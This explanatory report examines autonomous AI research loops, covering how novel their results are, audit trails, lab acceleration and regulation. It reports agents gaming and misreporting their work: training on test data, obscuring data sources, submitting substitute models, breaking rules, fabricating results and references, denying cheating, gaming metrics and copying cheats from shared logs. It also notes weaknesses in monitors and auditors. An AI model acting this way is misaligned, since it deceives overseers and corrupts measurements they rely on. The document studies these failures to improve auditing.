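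ScientistTwo improved on four-fifths of a set of strong recent papers, which is a considerable achievement, but each paper gave it a problem, a measure of success and a working method to improve. It also used results on the full benchmarks to choose and refine its ideas, so some of the gains come from selecting what scored well on those benchmarks.

Nam and colleagues present DynaSpec-RAG, a forecasting method, as an example of what ScientistTwo can invent. The starting method looked up similar stretches of past data and used them to adjust a forecast. ScientistTwo's version separates those stretches into slow trends and quick fluctuations, learns how much weight to give each, and turns the adjustment off when it does not help. Each part is familiar, and the combination is sensible. Average squared error fell by 2.5%, and average absolute error by 0.2%.

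Within ScientistTwo, a language model scored the ideas for novelty. Two AI reviewers then rated the finished papers. ScientistTwo had used one of them to revise its drafts, so the other's ratings are the better test. That reviewer would have accepted 69.4% of ScientistTwo's papers that were based on ICML spotlight papers, and 96.9% of the spotlight papers themselves. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of ScientistTwo's papers about equal overall to the human originals, with broader experiments and slightly weaker methods. They scored six aspects, but originality was not one of them. Nam and colleagues say they still want to move beyond "local algorithmic refinements".

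Agents that choose their own research question have not done better on novelty. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers gave the resulting papers low ratings for novelty and generality.

### New theorems from old and disputed methods

In mathematics, a new result is easier to separate from a new method. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

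The origin of the method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. It also says that prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model. A proof checker cannot settle this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea. The agents completed an extremely difficult argument in either case. They also found the method if OpenAI is right, but if Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the invention.

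The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a clearer case of exploration. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how many independent rational solutions it has. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. The curves they found are new, but *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, in Quanta Magazine (November 2026), traces the technique to work by Noam Elkies in 2006.

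### Ability, checking and the cost of experiments

Machine-learning loops have produced nothing as striking as the Navier–Stokes proof. This may be because agents lack research judgement. A general lack of ability explains it poorly, given what agents can do in mathematics. In the hidden-answer tests, agents gave up on good directions and misread their results. In the most favourable of these tests, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* by Du and Chung (2026), a team of agents recovered 62.7% of the findings withheld from three papers, but spent much of its effort on directions that researchers would consider unpromising.

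Machine learning also has no equivalent of a proof checker. Alexander Novikov said in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that his team focuses on problems where a program can verify every solution. A validation score, by contrast, is noisy, holds for one model size and one dataset, and may measure the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues repeated their search with text prediction as the only goal. The new winner was much better than the design from the original search at predicting the last words of passages from novels, but worse at reasoning and retrieval.

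Experiments also take a lot of computation. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, training one of Liu and colleagues' designs at 1.3 billion parameters took about 58 times as much computation as training one at the size used in the search. Testing a single winner at the larger size therefore took nearly as much computation as testing all 63 candidates at the smaller one. Ten thousand agents can work on different parts of a proof without training any models, but testing 10,000 architecture ideas requires a training run for each. An idea that works only in large models will also fail a small-scale test.

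The AI Scientist's papers received higher scores from an automated reviewer when it ran on newer models and when it could run more experiments per paper, which suggests that both help. But the reviewer was predicting acceptance, so its scores do not measure whether the ideas became more original. A more direct test would be to give GPT-6 Astra as many trials as ASI-Arch had, under Liu and colleagues' equal-computation rule. Specialists would search the literature for precedents before learning which designs performed best.

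## Whether the record can be audited

Specialists can check a design for precedents only if they can see what the agents did. An *audit trail* is the saved record from which an outsider can reconstruct what a loop tried, measured and claimed. Anyone who audits one has to answer five questions:

- What did the agents run?
- Are the scores honest measurements?
- Does the write-up match the log?
- Why did an agent make a particular proposal?
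- Does anyone have time to read it all?

### What the agents ran

The Carnegie Mellon search has a detailed public record. Its main part is a table with a row for each trial. Each row lists the specialist, its hypothesis, the earlier trial it built on, the status, the score, the time each phase took and the size of the submission. The software adds new rows but never rewrites old ones. A second file arranges the same trials as a family tree, so a reader can trace the final recipe back to the starting one.

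The nine status labels are especially useful to an outsider. "Keep" and "discard" cover trials with a valid score. The other seven give the reason a trial did not count: the code failed a check before training, crashed, produced too large a file, ran over time in training or in evaluation, missed the accuracy requirement, or hit a fault in the group's own software. If all seven were labeled only "failed", an outsider could not distinguish a hopeless idea from the z-loss trial, whose file was 2,056 bytes too large.

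Ning and colleagues published complete code only for kept trials and final recipes, which account for at most 45 of the 1,197 main trials, or under 4%. For the rest, readers get only the hypothesis and brief notes. They can't tell whether a discarded trial tested its idea or contained a bug, so the record is much better evidence about what worked than about what didn't.

The release also leaves out the full output of each run, the raw event log, the complete prompts as the agents received them, and the records of the program that supervised the search. Ning and colleagues say that readers do not need these files to inspect the scores or the final recipes. That may be true, but outsiders have to take on trust the claim that nobody intervened, because a restart, a pause or a changed instruction would most likely appear in the event log or the supervisor's records.

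Anyone auditing the record also has to trust that the table is complete. The rule against rewriting rows applies only to the software, so a person could still delete some before publication. Publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, every few hours during the search would make later deletions detectable with almost no extra work.

### Whether the scores are honest

Ning and colleagues checked which files their agents had edited. In NanoChat, no edit touched the evaluator or the program that reads the score from the training log. On CIFAR-10, every visible edit was to the training script. The Parameter Golf software used an older format for its event log, so the group relied on saved copies of the code instead. That check is weaker, and Parameter Golf accounts for 900 of the 1,197 trials.

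A list of edited files doesn't show what the code in the permitted files did. Outsiders can test the kept recipes by rerunning them. Running each one once would take at most about 156 H100-hours, around 3% of the upper limit for the searches that produced them. This would expose a false entry in the table. But a recipe that exploits a weakness in the evaluator would get the same false score again, so somebody also has to read the code.

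In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found many problems by having a language model read the agents' code. Each agent had ten hours on one H100 to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the evaluator or submitting a different model. The judge model inspected every run, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. In one round of audits, it flagged contaminated training data 23 times, across five agents.

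Some agents openly trained on test data, with comments in their scripts that described it as test material. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 made cosmetic changes that obscured where its training examples came from. Another agent repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted a ready-made one instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged a restriction early in a run and broke it more than four hours later, perhaps because the rule was no longer in the text the model could see. The Carnegie Mellon file check would have caught an agent that altered the evaluation code in an early version of PostTrainBench, but not the contaminated data.

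Opus 4.6 had the highest average score in PostTrainBench and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding things to exploit. Their results give that limited support, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average score and no flags. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, but CyberScoop reports that the institute saw no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat.

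Cheating can make a measurement almost useless. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate how long a software task can take a human before GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls to 50%. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Sol was also one of the two models that played down their lucky reruns in their InnovationEval write-ups.

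Cheating rates differ widely between models. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists the lowest and highest rates.

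| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate could matter in a long search, because the keep-or-discard rule favours anything that raises the score. If agents cheated in 0.8% of 1,197 trials and every cheat set a new best score, the log would contain about 10 false improvements alongside 45 real ones, so more than one in six kept changes would be false. This is a worst case, since good restrictions would block many attempts and Gray Swan's scenarios are not training searches. A low rate is also hard to interpret. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less often in tests, they may have learned to avoid detection.

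Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating, but an instruction alone is clearly a weak safeguard. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Autoresearch protects its evaluator mainly with an instruction of this kind. Its tasks are very different from the cybersecurity tasks, so the percentages may not carry over.

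### Cheating through a shared log

Agents that use the lineage to avoid old mistakes can also learn from it how an earlier agent cheated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by breaking a rule in the instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

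Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Agents in any loop with a keep-or-discard rule get a similar message.

When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 still cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always labelled as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

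Research loops keep failed trials in the lineage so that later agents can learn from them. But a trial that an auditor rejects for cheating should be kept in the audit trail and hidden from agents. The Carnegie Mellon software could probably do this easily, because the list of recent activity in its agents' prompts already leaves out trials that failed through the software's own faults.

Warnings from other agents worked better than rejection in some conditions. When nobody had labelled the cheat, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents who cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But when the record already listed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

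Vaid's tasks make cheating more tempting than most research does, because no honest solution could pass and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments. A training search usually leaves honest ways to improve. Copying also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7, the model behind every Carnegie Mellon agent, far more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy such tricks from teammates' code.

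Some evidence of copying comes from outside the laboratory. During the Parameter Golf contest, entries that broke the guidelines sometimes got unusually good scores, and OpenAI saw other contestants' agents copy the invalid ideas and build on them.

### Whether the write-up matches the log

An honest log is little use to someone who reads only the paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared agents' papers with the files behind them. It introduced ResearchArena, a simple set-up in which one agent picks an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Three agents each worked on 13 computer-science topics three times, producing 117 papers.

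An automated reviewer from Stanford scored each paper from the text alone on a scale from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, which they could read but not change. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files together. They sorted the experimental problems into three kinds:

- fabricated results, where the paper contradicts its own files or cites sources that do not exist
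- underpowered experiments, such as a single small dataset or one random seed
- a mismatch between plan and execution, such as a planned comparison that the agent never ran

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts its files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
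| Fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan and execution differ | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Judged on the text alone, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which got 5.42 from the same reviewer. Scores were 0.42 to 0.86 points lower in the review with access to the files, but that review also used a different reviewer and guidelines, so the files may not explain the whole drop. The contradictions are firmer evidence because the numbers in a paper can be checked directly against its results file. By the percentages above, about 44 of the 117 papers contradicted their own files. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the papers was good enough for a leading conference.

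Codex was the most reliable partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. All three models now have successors, so the rates may well have fallen, but readers could not use even a low rate to identify which papers to distrust.

Asking the agent may not help either. CyberScoop reports that models in the AI Security Institute's tests did not acknowledge their cheating, and that fewer than half described it as wrong when a user challenged them.

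People's descriptions of a search can also conflict with the record. The Carnegie Mellon appendix misstates NanoChat's training-data setting, and a reader without the trial-by-trial account would have missed the mistake.

### Why an agent made a proposal

An auditor can check whether a prediction based on an agent's stated reason was correct, even though that reason may not be what led to the agent's choice. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, published in June 2026, builds this check into a loop that trains spacecraft controllers. Before each run, the agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to state a hypothesis, the mechanism it expected, a comparison with the best result so far, and a numerical result that would count as failure. One log holds only successful experiments, which keeps the results uncluttered. A second log records every step, including invalid proposals and attempts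 to stop, so a reader can follow all of the agent's decisions.

The software also restricts how the agent can end a search. It rejects a claim of success if the agent has not reached the target score. Any other request to stop needs at least six completed experiments covering four kinds of change.

Advance predictions are informative only if they could easily have failed. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* does not report how often its agent's predictions failed. In the robot study at the California Institute of Technology, the agents' own experiments refuted 39 of 54 hypotheses, so those predictions had at least some risk of failing.

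The spacecraft searches ran in *blind mode*, which hides the target and the baseline score from the agent. This makes it harder for the agent to work backwards from the goal to a good answer, though it can still use what it learned about such settings in training. Blind mode also limits the history the agent sees to the settings and main score of each run. The agent therefore could not see its earlier explanations, which were available to an auditor, or compare its old predictions with the results.

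On the first problem, a rendezvous in orbit, the agent ran 57 experiments. Its best recipe missed the target point by 0.101 metres on average over ten new seeds, compared with 4.04 metres for the baseline. A random search over the same settings reached an error of 0.635 metres in 60 trials. On the second problem, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone. The agent's recipe met every safety condition on all ten seeds, but none of 24 random trials did.

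The random search is a weaker comparison than these figures suggest. In the rendezvous problem, it did not sample training runs as long as the agent's, and the paper calls the result suggestive. In the docking problem, more than half of the random trials ran without a safety filter that the agent always left on. The random trials that left it on still failed to dock reliably, but a random search with the filter always on would show how much of the agent's advantage came from that choice.

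After each search, the software undid the agent's changes one at a time and measured the effect. In the docking problem, only two changes mattered individually, adding example trajectories and training for longer, and a recipe with just those two still met the target. These tests show which explanations of the final result are worth considering, but not why the agent proposed the other changes.

Vaid's agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the record marked it as accepted. Experiments that changed only this label support that explanation, since agents copied the same cheat less often when it was not marked as accepted.

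### Who reads it all

At five minutes per trial, reading the 1,197 main Carnegie Mellon trials would take about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The 600 control trials would add another 50 hours. Five minutes is enough to read a row of the table and a short code change, but not to investigate carefully. In the shadow evaluations, work on the logs of just a few long runs took more than a hundred hours. The ten specialists submitted about 18 trials an hour, while a person spending five minutes on each can read 12, so one reader could not keep up even without breaks.

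OpenAI had a similar shortage of reviewers during Parameter Golf, which drew more than 2,000 submissions and sometimes hundreds in a day. Its staff could not inspect them all by hand and keep the leaderboard current, so they built a triage bot on Codex that monitored new entries and flagged some for human review. OpenAI judged and reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and confirmed that it had beaten the record when it was submitted. Contestants also made their own tools for checking entries against the rules.

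This division of work is sensible because a false record does more harm than a false entry far down the list. But OpenAI does not report how many invalid entries the bot missed. Reproducing only the winners also leaves the failures unchecked, and people are supposed to learn about those from a research log too.

Automated reviewers do best when the rule is specific. Vaid's reviewer had an exact definition of cheating and caught 171 of 172 cases. A simple script can compare the numbers in a paper with those in its results file, and a search of bibliographic databases can find references that do not exist. Such checks would have caught many of the fabrications in ResearchArena.

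Automated reviewers are much less reliable at judging research. Zhang and colleagues gave the Stanford reviewer 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers an average of 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, but the gap in the automated reviewer's scores was only 0.25 points. The researchers judged from its reviews that it would have accepted 52% of the papers the conference rejected. Even the reviewers with access to code and logs rated agents' papers too generously, partly because they gave credit for admitting negative results. Rank and colleagues also warn that their judge may miss contamination or flag legitimate runs.

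People can measure the reviewer's errors without reading the whole log. They could insert known faults into a copy of the log and count how many the reviewer finds, or read a random sample of the trials the reviewer has passed. If they read 60 such trials carefully and find no problems, the reviewer has probably missed problems in fewer than 5% of the trials it passed.

Random sampling also helps when there is no automated reviewer. If 12 of the 1,197 trials were dishonest, a random sample of 264 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. Reading that sample would take 22 hours at five minutes per trial. Spending another half hour on each of the 45 kept trials, which matter most to the final result, would bring the total to about 45 hours, less than half the time needed to read the whole log. The sample can be useful only if the release includes the code for discarded trials.

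## Use inside companies and review by outsiders

A company that runs a research loop on its own products has commercial reasons not to publish the log. If it withholds the log, outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of the search and on any independent evaluator it gives access to.

### Twelve weeks of book recommendations at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such deployment. Over twelve weeks, Amazon's book-recommendation group ran more than 220 experiments on two systems, both of which followed the design of Karpathy's autoresearch.

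One system turns each book into an *embedding*, a list of 128 numbers, so that books with similar buyers lie close together. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often the six books nearest to a customer's purchase include their next one. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors and cost hundreds of dollars. The group added agents in stages.

| Set-up | Best Recall@6 | Compared with hand tuning |
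|---|---|---|
| Engineers working by hand for four engineer-weeks | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| One agent changing settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| One agent rewriting the whole script | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| With a second agent that repairs code before it runs | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| With a third agent that redirects a stalled search | 6.90% | 1.82× |

Freedom to rewrite the code helped here, though it didn't in the autoresearch comparison by Ferreira and colleagues. But each stage inherited what the earlier ones found, so the table can't show how much each new agent contributed, as Chandran and colleagues partly concede. The added agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the original agent's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of the gain may come from the model.

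The 6.90% figure comes from the most favourable of 11 evaluation dates. The average over all 11 was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned score. That is still a large improvement, though a fair comparison would average the hand-tuned system's score over the same dates.

The agent also fixed a problem that nobody had assigned to it. The embeddings relied on records of which books people bought together, and about 83% of the catalogue had no such records. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and wrote a fallback that places a book using only its text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. Such a fallback is standard for items without a purchase history, but the agent had to recognize that it was needed. It could do so because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

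The other system sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters. Its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes on one processor and cost a few dollars each. The main score, *weighted coherence*, measures how similar the books within a cluster are. An agent raised it from 0.348 to 0.691 without people redirecting it. People then changed the instructions three times, and the last change, to combine text with customer behaviour, led to the best score of 0.735.

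The agent had raised coherence just by making more and smaller clusters, until many at the deeper levels held a single book. People had to limit the number of levels and add a measure of whether the clusters were usable. Chandran and colleagues' agent gamed the metric with the evaluator locked, though they write elsewhere that an agent that can't change the evaluator can't do this. In 15 runs, it never met all three of the group's criteria at once. People concluded that the criteria conflicted and designed a separate processing step outside the model.

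### What went wrong and what people did

Most of the other failures were more ordinary. Crashes, memory errors and similar faults spoiled 18% of the embedding experiments (about 11). In one run of the clustering system, 11 experiments in a row exceeded the evaluator's time limit before a person intervened. The clustering agent also tried training for 100 epochs at least six times, despite instructions that this had failed and should not be tried again.

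People wrote the instructions, designed the scores, checked results between runs and decided when to try a different kind of input. In the embedding system, the third agent took over part of that last task. When progress stalled, it told the main agent that the problem was the input data, not the model. Recall@6 then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments. The standard deviation between evaluation dates was 0.28 points, so part of that rise could be chance unless the group scored all the experiments on the same date.

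Chandran and colleagues estimate that the loops saved about eight engineer-weeks. By their description, that total includes the time engineers would have spent on failed experiments and needless repeats, which is not really a saving. They do not mention subtracting the time people spent building and supervising the system. Both scores are also offline substitutes for measuring customer behaviour, and live trials were still under way when they wrote.

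### AgentX and its auditor

*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentX-Model, a system for industrial recommenders. It runs on GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. One agent writes research proposals and another carries them out. The best evidence from the system comes from live trials. In the five most recent launch reviews, the company's own tests on users showed gains such as 0.3–0.8% more watch time from a model that needed about 10% less computation. Yang and colleagues report the gains only as rough ranges.

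The headline offline result is much weaker. Over about 25 days, 560 of 636 experiments beat the business baseline on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Yang and colleagues point out that many experiments started from a model that already beat the baseline. They also counted any gain above 0.000001, although repeated runs of the same code in the main setting had a standard deviation of 0.0022.

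A better test is whether an experiment beat every earlier one it built on. In the main setting, 7 of 77 attempts to refine a result did so, as did 5 of 120 attempts to combine results. The total gain was 0.0237, far too large to be noise. In the most heavily optimized setting, the best of 47 experiments gained 0.0018. By the formula given earlier, the best of 47 identical models would look about 0.0024 better through noise alone, so this gain could be noise.

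A separate *Auditor* has to approve each proposal before the experiment can use any training time. The Auditor runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the proposal but works in its own conversation. It checks whether the proposed change, the starting code and the planned measurement would together answer the research question. One proposal was meant to correct a model that predicted too high, but it targeted a different prediction from the faulty one. In another case, the agent proposed to combine two earlier models by adding a component that the first model already had. The Auditor rejected that proposal and then its revision, which put a new component in the wrong place. Both original drafts had passed the automatic checks.

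### What a machine reviewer can replace

The Auditor caught mistakes that a careful colleague would find by reading the code. There is a good case for automating this review. AgentX-Model delivered 262 proposals in ten days, and a person who spent 20 minutes on each would need almost nine hours every day. The two documented corrections took about 20 and 27 minutes, less than a wasted training run would usually take.

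It is unknown how often the Auditor approves a bad proposal. Yang and colleagues describe two successes but no sample of approved proposals that people checked afterwards. Because the writer and the Auditor use the same model, they may also make the same mistakes, even in separate conversations.

Amazon's group tried a reviewer that described bugs for the main agent to fix, but in one campaign it returned unreadable output 14 times in a row. The group replaced it with an agent that rewrites the code itself, which corrected 14 bugs on its first use. One of those bugs would have left an eight-processor job running on a single processor for more than ten hours. This arrangement prevents waste but makes the review less independent, because the reviewer now also writes code, and no person or other agent checks its edits before the run.

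Neither kind of reviewer can replace the people who decide what the system is for. The AgentX Auditor could check that a repair targeted the right prediction, but business staff noticed from live use that the predictions were too high. At Amazon, people noticed that the clusters had become useless. A machine could run a usability check, but only after somebody had written it and specified what customers find usable.

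In AgentX-Model, people also set the goals, approve lasting changes to the agents' tools and memory, and control deployment. Other industrial systems divide the work similarly. *AutoLR* (2026) automates the work up to a launch review but leaves the review meeting to people, and *RecEvolve* (2026) keeps people as "strategic observers and high-level innovators". *Auto-RecSys* (2026) reports a large reduction in the human time each experiment takes, which is a benefit only if that time was not spent on useful checking.

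A replay of the AgentX archive raises some doubt about how much the agents' judgement helps in choosing the next experiment. Yang and colleagues let several methods pick 20 experiments from the records and then revealed the results. In the largest set, random picks reached an average best AUC of 0.7823, and an agent choosing freely reached 0.7800. Each method had only three runs, so the difference means little. The archive also contained only experiments that people or agents had already thought worth running, which makes random selection look better than it would in a new search.

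### What the AI companies say about their own research

A frontier laboratory's research produces its next model, which may then do more of the research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic says no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, but one could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

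The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress. If coding took half of a laboratory's time and became instantaneous, while everything else took as long as before, the laboratory would work only twice as fast. Researchers may also test ideas they would once have dismissed when code is easy to produce. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on outside scrutiny of Anthropic, reports that one of the company's researchers said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them.

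OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Public targets like these don't show which decisions a company's agents already make without human supervision.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about research inside a frontier company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

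METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the speedup look larger than it is.

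METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much of the change was due to AI. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they were right, a faster researcher still has to wait for training runs and may choose the wrong experiment.

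The assessment mostly covers AI helping people and provides little evidence about loops that run without them. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. A company can speed up considerably while people still make the main research decisions, so the doubling does not show that unattended agents have become good at making those decisions.

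### When a company meets its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than an increase in compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

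The company's public statements moved towards that threshold over several months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

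In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the company was to its own limit.

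METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought the company had already met it.

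On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it counts an expected speed-up as much as an observed one. Applying a safety threshold this way is cautious, since the company does not have to wait for proof, but the statement is hard to check because outsiders can't see the forecasts.

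METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met the observed version of the threshold. METR compared the current rate of progress with the average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If that rate was higher than METR's average, progress could be twice as fast as the average and still fall short of the policy's threshold.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets its critical level for self-improvement much higher than Anthropic's threshold. One way to reach OpenAI's level is to achieve a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

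### What the law requires

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, human oversight of a high-risk system means that people must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, stay alert to trusting it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article does not require them to intervene in any particular case. A search that runs without intervention could therefore meet the definition if a competent person was monitoring it and free to act. The definition would fit less well if the operators had ruled out overriding the search's scores, as at Carnegie Mellon.

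The article is unlikely to cover either that search or Amazon's, because the Act's high-risk uses are in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Most autonomous research loops run before a product goes on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development at that stage, except for testing in real-world conditions.

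Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development. It is less clear how far this duty applies to a model that a company uses for its own research and never releases.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default.

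Outsiders cannot get those summaries through the state's public-records law. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. Because these disclosure rules are about catastrophic risk, they do not require a company to report how fast its research is going or how many experiments run without supervision.

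### Reasons for secrecy and the need for evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's assessment that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and of what might slow research down. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

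This argument has some merit even for people who care only about safety. If a document explains how to double the pace of AI research, publishing it could make every laboratory harder to oversee. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. Outsiders cannot tell which redactions safety alone would justify.

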